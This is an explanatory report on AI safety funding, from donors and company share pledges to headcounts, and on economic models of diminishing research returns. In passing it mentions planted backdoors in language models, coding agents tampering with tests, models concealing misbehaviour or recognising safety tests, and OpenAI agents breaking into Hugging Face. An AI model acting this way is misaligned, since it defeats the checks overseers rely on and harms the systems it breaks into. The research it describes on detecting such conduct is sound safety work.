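# Diminishing returns to AI safety funding and the shortage of researchers

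## How money becomes alignment research, and how much money there is

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. It is one part of AI safety, a looser term that also covers policy work and defences against AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. Donors, governments and AI companies fund alignment research. Donors' spending has risen steeply since 2023, and it could rise much further as the founders and employees of AI companies turn their shares into donations. The amount of useful research would probably not rise as fast, because the field is small and depends on people with uncommon skills. When money grows faster than the supply of such people, economists expect diminishing returns, meaning that each further dollar buys less than the one before.

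Alignment research addresses the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and harms people in the process. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, described examples of this work in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which invited grant applications in 21 research areas. In one area, researchers deliberately train a language model to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger, then test whether standard safety training detects or removes the fault. In another, they apply a simple classifier, called a probe, to a network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and check whether the probe can flag a harmful action. A smaller part of the list is theoretical, such as work on why trained networks generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Open Philanthropy wanted some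 of the work to help with AI agents near human ability and some to hold up for systems far beyond it. It conceded that fundamental research on those more advanced systems often takes many years to yield usable techniques.

Alignment researchers work for four kinds of employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own alignment teams, which can study the newest models before outsiders see them. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, FAR.AI and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Professors and doctoral students work on alignment at universities, and several governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Companies pay their teams from revenue and investors' capital and don't publish comparable budgets for them, so the philanthropic and public totals below leave out a good part of the field's payroll.

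### From a donor to a finding

Suppose a nonprofit wants $1.2 million over two years to find out whether probes can catch models trained to misbehave. The nonprofit and its budget are made up, but the application procedure is the one Open Philanthropy used in 2025.

The money starts with donors, who decide how much to give, when, and to which cause. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the couple had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, while about $11 billion remained in Moskovitz's own name and roughly $10 billion in their foundation, Good Ventures. They want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, but have found that hard because it keeps growing. Other donors hold up the process because they prefer another cause or because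 their wealth is in shares they are not yet allowed to sell.

A grantmaker then finds, investigates and recommends projects for a funder to pay for. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest and aimed to answer within two weeks. Promising applicants then sent a research plan, a description of their organisation, a timeline and a budget. A short video call was usually enough to decide on a small grant, while larger grants took further discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide about two months after the application, and it ran legal checks before paying. This process takes the time of people who can tell a good proposal from a merely plausible one, and they know some subjects better than others. Open Philanthropy said that its 21 research areas leaned towards those its evaluators were familiar with. A strong proposal on a less familiar subject can stall because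 nobody on the staff feels able to judge it.

The grant then needs an organisation that can employ people, sign contracts for computing power and answer for the results. If none exists, somebody has to found one. In 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to fund new organisations but warned that they would face more investigation and a higher bar. By September 2026 the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was advertising for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* is a public call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives, because it sees serious unsolved problems "that no one owns". Funders do not usually have to seek out applicants, so the call suggests that Coefficient Giving sees a shortage of founders.

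Inside the organisation, a senior researcher takes over, meaning someone who can set a research direction, work without supervision and supervise others. In the probe project, she decides which kinds of misbehaviour to plant, what would count as catching them, and which result would persuade a sceptic. If she already supervises as many people as she can, the project waits or goes ahead under somebody less able. Junior researchers do most of the daily work of training the doctored models, writing the code and looking through the failures. They need enough engineering skill to do this and have to accept a salary that a nonprofit can pay.

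The experiment needs computing power and a suitable model. Open Philanthropy offered quick grants for access to commercial models and for rented computers, but the behaviour being studied may appear only in a model that a company has not released. A finding also has to be correct, reach the people who train AI systems, and change what they do. If no developer adopts a working probe, it adds to knowledge but does not make any deployed system safer.

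The step with the least capacity limits how many projects can take place. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year donors offer enough money for 40 projects like this one, grantmakers can investigate 25, organisations can house 20, and senior researchers can direct 12. Only 12 projects take place, and doubling the donors' offer would not change that. Three more senior researchers, each able to direct one project, would raise the total to 15 with no new money. Real limits are less rigid, because a funder can use money to increase capacity at a step, for instance by paying a university to release a professor from teaching. But this takes time, and capacity is easier to increase at some steps than at others.

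In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on its call for proposals. It had substantially more available if the quality of applications justified it, so the total would depend on the supply of good proposals. It described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand for funding there was.

Larger grants pass through the same steps, and their effects can show up well after the payment. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood already had a team with the necessary skills, which an emergency grant could not have assembled in a few weeks.

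### What funders spend now

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its two relevant funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally, made 226 public grants in 2025, totaling about $400 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed a little over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funds bring the total for 2025 to around $550 million.

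That total somewhat overstates the money reaching researchers, since funders sometimes give to one another. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the organisation obtained that sum in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others, so adding it to the funders' own totals would count much of it twice. A large part of the $550 million supports policy work, training programmes and the study of other catastrophic risks rather than alignment research. The $40 million that Open Philanthropy planned for technical proposals in its 2025 call was about a tenth of its AI safety grants for the year, although it also funded technical work outside the call.

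Figures for earlier years are less reliable. No tally for 2023 or 2024 covers the same list of funders, so we can say only that philanthropic spending was very roughly $100 million a year. For 2026, the main funders' announcements and their grants in the first half of the year, extrapolated to the full year, suggest a total of about $1.8 billion, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving. Even if the 2026 total is a third too high, donors will have doubled their spending in a year.

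The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is new to giving at this scale. It owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth around $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. That month it pledged $25 billion to health and what it calls AI resilience, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) noted that this pledge had no time frame. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the following year, with life sciences first among the purposes. The AI resilience programme covers model safety, but also the protection of young users and preparation for biological threats, including natural ones. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the nonprofit paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024. Just under $2 million of that went to two AI safety grants, one to a fund that has since disbanded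 and one to the University of California, Berkeley. To meet the newer pledge, the foundation has to build a staff that can give away more than a hundred times as much as it did in 2024.

Governments provide less money. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a new taskforce, which became the UK AI Security Institute and has since run on tens of millions of pounds a year. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund for outside researchers. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years for its institute. These institutes spend much of their money on testing company models and advising ministers, so governments spend less on alignment research than these figures suggest.

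Critics of the field count the money differently. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival). David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, cited her research as evidence that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. One of her maps shows a total of $2.9 billion. The map is a useful guide to who funds whom but a poor measure of spending, because its total combines money that groups received years ago with money they might receive later, and so does not represent a budget for any year.

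### Anthropic's listing and the pledges attached to it

Far larger sums depend on the stock market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gave the offering price as $83 a share, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has yet to issue.

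Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Earlier in the year, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion, based on February's $380 billion valuation, and a later estimate in Spear's was $86.8 billion. The estimates rose because the company's valuation did, not because the founders pledged a larger share. After the listing, the shares fell from an opening price of $111.50 to $88.30 at the close of the second day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and to below $83 by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value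 by about $1.35 billion. The Dagens PS article also notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them, which matters more in the long run.

Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* describes a planned fund that would receive 5 per cent of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline the company has yet to disclose. The fund and the company's other programmes would together devote about 20 per cent of its shares to public purposes. One of those programmes matches employees' gifts of equity with company shares, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half the staff take part.

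Very little of this can become grants right away. Insiders at a newly listed company normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most of them must commit in advance to the number of shares, the price and the date, and many must then wait 60 days before a sale. KSL reported that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives a consistent schedule, in which the largest single batch is released after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is sooner, so by mid-May. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the founders cannot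 sell most of their stock for 365 days, so the $112 billion is largely out of reach until late November 2027.

### Forecasts of new giving, and how much might go to AI safety

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the most widely quoted forecast in a blog post in May 2026. She estimated an additional $37 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy, based on the valuations of the leading American AI companies and what their owners say they intend to give. In September, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, put the figure at roughly $40 billion a year, which he compared to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan noted that Berger presented this as a modelled projection and that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI completing their listings. Anthropic has since done so. The Economist's estimate of $430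 billion, which Spear's also quoted, is the total that the two listings could release for charity, not a yearly amount. At $40 billion a year, it would last a little under eleven years if share prices stayed the same.

A listing makes giving possible, but share prices still have to hold up and owners have to sell or donate their shares. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed "to empty the safe", though he thought the sense of urgency around AI might make this generation different. Donated money can also sit in a donor-advised fund without reaching a charity. These funds give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them recommend grants later, and they held about $326 billion in the United States in 2024. Ransohoff estimated that Anthropic's employees could have up to $60 billion in them after the listing. Ben Morton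 Wright, who founded a consultancy for philanthropists, told Spear's that he was not yet seeing hard evidence of billions going to large problems.

Nobody has promised most of this money to AI safety. The founders' pledge doesn't specify a cause. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups of people, or respond to AI's effects on workers. The first gift from a co-founder after the listing may go to a savings programme for American children, if remarks by the US Treasury Secretary prove right. Even funders with a long record in AI safety give heavily to other causes. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026)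 shows that profits from an investment in an AI company can pay for mosquito nets.

There are still reasons to expect AI safety to receive a meaningful share. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and ranks AI among its main concerns. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, described several advisory organisations ready to steer such donors towards AI safety projects. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has written that the company's staff could become major donors to the nonprofits that might one day review its safety claims. Critics quoted in the Transformer article expect donors to avoid groups that want to slow the industry down.

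If 1 per cent of $37 billion a year went to AI safety, that would be $370 million, or two thirds of what philanthropic funders spent on it in 2025. Five per cent would be $1.85 billion, on top of the about equal amount that funders expect to spend in 2026. Both percentages are illustrative, since there is no good evidence on the true one.

The table sorts the sums by how firm they are. Only the first group has been available to pay anyone's salary in full.

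| Status | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Philanthropic funders, 2023 and 2024 | Very roughly $100 million a year | AI safety | Partial tallies |
| Spent | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | About $400 million | AI safety and related risks | Public grant lists |
| Spent | Other philanthropic funders, 2025 | About $150 million | AI safety | Funders' figures, with some double counting |
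| Spent | OpenAI's nonprofit, 2024 | $7.6 million | All causes; about $2 million for AI safety | Observer |
| Committed | UK AI Security Institute | £100 million at launch in 2023; tens of millions a year since | Testing, research and advice | Government budgets |
| Committed | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2024) | Testing and standards | Congressional funding |
| Committed | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing | Government budget |
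| Committed | OpenAI Foundation, year from March 2026 | $1 billion | Health, jobs, AI resilience and other causes | WTOP News |
| Committed, no date | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | WTOP News |
| Committed, revocable | Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | No cause named | KSL |
| Planned | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | Public purposes, still open | Sultan and Shah |
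| Expected | Philanthropic funders, 2026 | About $1.8 billion | AI safety | Announcements and half-year figures |
| Expected | New American philanthropy | $37–100 billion a year | All causes | Spear's |

### How many people do the work

The best recent headcount is Stephen McAleese's, published in September 2025. He estimated the number of full-time AI safety staff at each organisation active in the field and arrived at a total of about 1,100 people, with about 600 in technical research and about 500 in other work such as policy. His comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. The method depends on judgement in several places, especially inside AI companies, where it is hard to separate work that makes a model safer from work that makes it a better product. It can also miss academics who work on alignment without using the word. The true number could easily be several hundred higher, and it has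 probably grown since.

Suppose one person's work costs $400,000 a year, an illustrative figure that includes salary, overheads and computing power. The $1.85 billion from the 5 per cent example would then pay for about 4,600 people, more than four times as many as McAleese counted in the entire field.

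## Why ten times the money need not bring ten times the progress

Adding 4,600 people to a field of 1,100 would make it about five times as large. It would bring five times the progress only if the newcomers achieved as much as the people already there, which is unlikely even if they are just as clever.

The average return on funding is all the progress so far divided by all the money spent, while the marginal return is the extra progress that the next dollar buys. Suppose funders spend $10 million on alignment grants and get ten useful findings, then spend another $10 million and get four. The average return is now 0.7 findings per million dollars, but the second $10 million bought only 0.4 per million. A donor who judges by the average will therefore expect too much from her own gift.

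Returns in this example are diminishing, but the second $10 million still produced some progress. Returns are negative only if extra spending leaves the field worse off than before. In alignment research, this could happen if a new grant drew a senior researcher away from a good project to run a poor one, or paid for a weak test that convinced a developer that an unsafe model was safe. But diminishing returns are not evidence that the field is near this point. They also don't show that a donor should stop giving, because that depends on what the same money would achieve elsewhere.

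### Four causes of diminishing returns

Funders pay for the best projects first. Suppose a grantmaker ranks 60 proposals and can afford 20. If her budget triples, she will fund 40 more that she had already judged worse. A test of whether a model can evade probes might rank near the top of her list, and a repeat of an old probe study on a slightly larger model might rank near the bottom. How quickly returns fall depends on how well she can rank proposals. If her scores are little better than chance, the fiftieth proposal will be about as good as the fifth.

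Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Two AI companies may each build a monitor that catches coding agents tampering with tests, and neither may publish the details for fear of helping people evade it. Suppose there are ten equally promising ideas and each team picks one at random. Five teams will cover about four of the ideas on average, while 50 teams will cover nearly all ten, so ten times as many teams explore only 2.4 times as many ideas. Some repetition is worth funding because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes, but the fifth team to try an idea rarely adds much.

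Over time, researchers run out of easy problems. Two people might need a few months to show that a simple probe detects a planted backdoor (misbehaviour that a hidden trigger sets off). The next step is to detect misbehaviour that nobody planted, in a model that may have learned to conceal it, and this could take a larger team several years. Spreading the same work over more years can reduce duplication, but the remaining problems will still be harder than the ones already solved.

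Finally, one input may stay fixed while funding grows. For example, a shortage of senior researchers can hold back projects that donors would pay for. Limited access to models can have the same effect. Suppose a company lets five outside teams study an unreleased model. If funders double the teams' budgets, each team can hire more people and rent more computers, but still only five teams have access, and the extra staff soon have to wait their turn to use the model.

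Some of these causes last longer than others. The company can admit more teams, and the field can train more supervisors, so returns that fall steeply in the year of a funding surge may partly recover later. But if returns fall because the easy problems have been solved, they won't recover unless somebody invents a new method.

### Two formulas

The simplest way to put numbers on diminishing returns is a power law:

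P = k × S^θ

In the formula P = kS^θ, P is progress, S is spending, k is a constant that sets the units, and θ is the elasticity, the percentage by which progress rises when spending rises by one per cent. Multiplying spending by ten multiplies progress by 10^θ, so ten times the money brings ten times the progress only if θ is 1. Returns diminish if θ is between 0 and 1 and increase if it is above 1.

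| θ | Progress at ten times the spending | What the next dollar then buys, compared with before | Spending needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 20% | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 50% | 2.7 times |

Under a power law, the marginal return is always θ times the average return. If θ is 0.3, the next dollar buys 30 per cent of what the average dollar has bought so far.

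Philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2026 may be about eighteen times its yearly level in 2023 and 2024. That increase would multiply yearly progress by 2.4, 4.2 or 7.6 for the three values of θ. These are only rough estimates, because companies and governments also pay for research and the field has had little time to adjust.

The other common formula is logarithmic:

P = k × ln(S) + c

Here c is another constant. Each doubling of spending adds the same amount of progress, so going from $1 million to $2 million adds as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The marginal return is k/S, so at ten times the spending an extra dollar buys a tenth as much progress. This fall is steeper than in any row of the table.

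When people apply the logarithmic formula to research, S usually means all the money a field has ever spent. Suppose a field has spent $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all, and its budget then jumps to $1 billion a year. Its total spending doubles in the first year, and by the formula it makes about seven times as much progress that year as it would have made on the old budget. Over the first ten years at the new budget, it spends ten times as much but makes only about three and a half times as much progress. Returns fall in this example because the field works through its problems faster. The formula leaves out any shortage of staff or supervisors, which would limit progress most in the first year.

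### The case for logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas with many different problems. He meant it, like Moore's law, as a good first approximation that holds over a reasonable range.

His argument starts from a collection of problems, each with a cost and a benefit. He assumes that the costs are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that expensive problems are on the whole no more valuable than cheap ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. As a made-up example, suppose ten problems cost $100,000 each to solve, ten cost $1 million each and ten cost $10 million each. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $1 million in total, the next ten $10 million and the last ten $100 million. Each batch costs ten times as much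 as the one before but brings roughly the same benefit.

Researchers don't fully know in advance how much effort each problem will take or how much benefit solving it will bring, so Cotton-Barratt compared different ways of choosing problems. At one extreme, a perfectly informed field starts with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort, while at the other, a completely ignorant field spreads its effort equally over all of them. He expected real fields to fall between the two, and found roughly logarithmic returns at both extremes, although returns fell more slowly in the ignorant field. In one example, the field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000 under equal spreading, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under a strict logarithmic law.

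Cotton-Barratt offered suggestive evidence for logarithmic returns. If returns are logarithmic and a field's resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science, had found this pattern in the 1970s by counting first-rate discoveries. In the United States, regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly constant rate despite exponentially growing resources, though Cotton-Barratt allowed that this may have other causes. He expected the law not to hold at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, or near its end, when they may be lower. He also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields and a square-root relation (a power law with θ = 0.5) in new ones. Alignment research is young, so the square-root relation is probably more relevant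 to it, but the number of first-rate contributors is a poor measure of progress.

Donors' calculations often assume logarithmic returns. Effective altruists commonly estimate the value of extra resources by multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, where tractability is the share of the problem that people solve for a given percentage increase in resources. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that if importance and tractability stay constant as total resources grow, progress must be logarithmic. Each 1 per cent increase then solves the same share of the problem, so each extra dollar solves less as the total grows. A donor who treats importance and tractability as constant has therefore assumed how fast returns diminish before looking at any evidence about the field.

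### What economists have measured

Economists who study long-run growth use an equation that separates duplication from the using-up of easy ideas. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it as

Ȧ/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from productivity. Ȧ/A is its growth rate, and R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers multiply the growth rate by only about 3.2. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the field needs 2^β times as much effective research to keep growing at the same rate.

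If the number of researchers stays constant, the equation implies that the stock of ideas they reach depends on R^λ multiplied by the time they work. A staff ten times as large gets as far in one year as the original staff would in ten years if λ is 1, but only as far as it would in about three years if λ is 0.5. The problems get harder at the same points in both cases, so crowding alone accounts for the difference.

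In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the second effect. For the whole American economy and for a range of industries, products and firms, they compared the growth rate of productivity with the effective number of researchers working to raise it. If ideas were not getting harder to find, growth should speed up as the number of researchers rises. In their best-known case, the density of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. They found declining research productivity everywhere they looked, including in crop yields and in treatments for cancer and heart disease.

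Jones turns these findings into estimates of β, which range from about 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The estimate for the American economy as a whole is about 3 if λ is 1. The chip figure is consistent with the 18-fold rise in research effort, since twenty doublings raise density about a millionfold and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16. At 0.2, each doubling of density raises the effort needed for the next by only 15 per cent, whereas a doubling of corn yields would raise it at least 64-fold.

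The chip case also shows that whether returns fall can depend on how progress is measured. Chip researchers became far less productive in percentage terms, but each added far more transistors than their predecessors had, because doubling a dense chip adds more transistors than doubling a sparse one. For corn and soybeans, researchers' productivity fell in absolute terms as well. Nobody has established whether progress in alignment should be measured in percentages or in absolute steps, and the choice could turn falling returns into rising ones.

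Later economists have disputed what the decline means. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of it comes from a fall in the average ability of researchers. The people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so a growing profession recruits people less suited to it. They estimated the effect from earnings data across sectors and expect it to last only while research takes a growing share of workers. Alignment research is expanding much faster than research as a whole, so the effect may be stronger there.

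Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that patents per unit of research input in American firms have been rising. Firms whose patents grow faster still tend to have faster growth in labour productivity, much as they did four decades ago. The decline has been in the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* takes a similar view, that ideas may simply have become harder to sell. Patents are not a very reliable measure of good ideas, since firms also file them to keep rivals out, so Fort and colleagues have not settled the matter. But their work does show that growth per researcher can fall for reasons outside the laboratory. In alignment, a technique that no developer adopts would look the same from outside as one that nobody found.

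Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in products as different as cotton and computer chips, which is a good reason to expect alignment researchers to run out of easy findings too. But their numbers do not carry over to alignment. They come from decades of work on mature technologies with an agreed measure of success, such as bushels per acre, and even among those technologies the estimates of β differ more than thirtyfold. Alignment has no such measure, and the systems its researchers study change every few months, which can make old findings obsolete but can also open up new easy ones.

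### From money to progress in three steps

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in researchers, so their results start at a point where somebody has already turned the money into staff. A donor has to think about the earlier steps as well. A useful way to do this is to split θ into three elasticities and multiply them:

θ = (money to researchers) × (researchers to competent work) × (competent work to progress)

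Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7. One per cent more money then increases the number of researchers by 0.5 per cent, the amount of competent work by 0.4 per cent and progress by 0.28 per cent. So θ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Ten times the money produces 3.2 times as many researchers, 2.5 times as much competent work, and 1.9 times as much progress. Progress less than doubles because part of the increase is lost at each step, though no single loss looks disastrous.

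The number of researchers grows more slowly than funding if employers have to offer higher pay to recruit people and also raise the pay of existing staff. In this example, spending per researcher more than triples. Competent work grows more slowly than the number of researchers if newcomers are less able or get less supervision. Progress grows more slowly than competent work if teams duplicate one another's work, use up the easy findings or take on less valuable projects.

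The weakest step offers the most room for improvement. If the number of researchers rose in full proportion to the money, θ would be 0.56, and ten times the money would bring 3.6 times the progress. If instead all the extra researchers did work as competent as the present ones do, and the other two values stayed the same, θ would rise only to 0.35, and ten times the money would bring 2.2 times the progress. A funder with some idea of the real values could use this comparison to decide whether to pay for recruitment or for supervision.

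The illustration holds computing power and research methods fixed. Money can also buy AI labour, or larger experiments for the researchers a field already has, and either would offer a way to make progress without hiring. The three values would also change over time. Employers who can find few qualified people this year may find many more after five years of good salaries, so θ should be larger for a lasting increase in funding than for a sudden one.

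### Small fields, missing methods and rare successes

Returns can increase in a very small field, contrary to the assumption so far that they diminish from the start. A lone researcher has nobody to check her work and has to build every tool herself, while a field of a hundred can share tools. If a public collection of models with planted faults costs $2 million to build, it costs that much whether three teams use it or fifty. With enough such savings, θ can exceed 1.

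This argument was stronger for alignment research as a whole when the field had a few dozen people than it is now, with 600 or more in technical work. It may still apply to particular topics. If 600 researchers were split equally among the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, each area would have fewer than 30. In practice, a few areas probably have many more and others almost none. A second or third team in a nearly empty area could make the first team more productive, even while the thirtieth team working on probes adds little.

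Researchers also may not do the easy problems first. Alignment has no agreed method, and researchers disagree about which problems matter, so nobody has a list of them in order of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's model partly answers this doubt, because returns were still roughly logarithmic when nobody could tell easy problems from hard ones. But the model has a fixed set of problems, and solving any of them counts as progress. If a whole approach to alignment turns out to be mistaken, the easy results within it were worth little, and useful spending may not have started yet.

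Some people who make this objection also regard alignment as a single problem, which researchers will either solve or not. On this view, failing to solve it with $100 million a year does not show that $100 billion a year would fail. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* analyses a problem of this kind, which is solved once total effort reaches some unknown threshold. Suppose funders believe the threshold lies between $100 million and $100 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Raising total spending from $100 million to $1 billion then gives a one-in-three chance of success. Going on to $10 billion adds another one in three, at ten times the cost. The result is all or nothing, but the expected return on each dollar still falls as the logarithmic formula predicts. It would not fall this way if funders had good reason to think the threshold was high, because nearly all the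 chance of success would then come from the later spending.

The lack of an agreed method also makes it harder for grantmakers to rank proposals. More of the first grants would then go to poor projects, so returns would start lower than in a field where everyone can recognise the best work, and they would fall more slowly as funding grew.

A few projects may also produce most of the value. *Economic returns of research* (Sornette and Zajdenweber, 1998) discusses research returns in terms of a Pareto law, in which most results are small and a few are so large that they make up much of the total. Cotton-Barratt excludes such extreme cases from his argument because one huge discovery would make the curve jump suddenly.

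We cannot work out how fast returns diminish just from knowing that successes are rare. Suppose one project in a hundred leads to a breakthrough and nobody can tell in advance which one. Funding 200 projects instead of 20 raises the expected number of breakthroughs from 0.2 to 2, so returns do not diminish at all. If breakthroughs after the first add nothing, the expected benefit rises a little under fivefold, because the chance of at least one breakthrough rises from 18 to 87 per cent. And if funders can recognise the most promising projects, they will include them in the first 20, and the other 180 will add much less. A donor who expects a few large successes therefore has a reason to fund many projects only if she also doubts that grantmakers can identify them in advance.

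### Why nobody knows the true value

Nobody has measured θ for alignment research, so any value in use is a guess, including those in the table. People who know the field well could reasonably defend values from below 0.3 to above 0.7.

Research inputs and outputs are hard to measure even in ordinary economics. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, lists research spending and the number of full-time researchers as the usual measures of input, and patents and productivity as the usual measures of output. It warns of many difficulties in choosing between them. The choice matters in the dispute over Bloom and colleagues' findings, because research productivity appears to fall when economists measure output by economic growth and to rise when they count patents.

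Alignment researchers seldom patent anything, and their work does not appear in productivity statistics. Counting papers would reward teams for splitting one result into several papers. Scores on safety tests improve when models get better at recognising the tests. The most important outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, which looks the same whether the research worked or the danger never existed. Data on spending is also incomplete because of companies' unpublished budgets.

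One simple method in the survey is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. By McAleese's estimates, the field's staff grew from 400 to about 1,100 between 2022 and 2025. A panel of experts could easily disagree about whether the field now produces twice as much useful work a year as in 2022 or one and a half times as much. The elasticity of progress with respect to staff would be about 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

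## What it means to say the field is short of talent rather than money

Donors and researchers often say that alignment research is short of talent rather than money. This is an odd claim, since employers can normally fill jobs by paying more. If a charity can't find an accountant at $60,000 a year but could find one at $90,000, most people would say it was short of money.

A nonprofit with a large grant can fill a post by hiring a senior safety researcher away from a university, but the field still has the same number of senior researchers as before. Money increases the total only if it is used to recruit people from other work, train new ones or keep some who would have left, and all of this takes time.

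*Talent vs. funding constraints*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anyone suitable. The funding-constrained one has less than $1 million a year, which only just covers its costs, and can't afford the suitable people who have asked it for work. The example leaves open whether the richer organisation could have found someone by offering twice the salary.

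### Three meanings of a talent shortage

Some people who say a field is short of talent mean that posts stay empty at the pay employers offer. This claim is the easiest to check, but it is the weakest evidence of a shortage, because the pay may be too low. Vipul Naik raised this possibility in an essay listed in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*. Posts also don't always stay empty. The blogger agent18 noted in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* that Open Philanthropy set out to hire five generalist researchers in 2018 and succeeded.

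Employers can have good reasons not to raise pay. One comes from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that did much to popularise the idea of a talent gap. Its *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent to attract one more person, and gives everyone the raise out of fairness. If the old salary was $100,000, the payroll goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the eleventh person costs $210,000.

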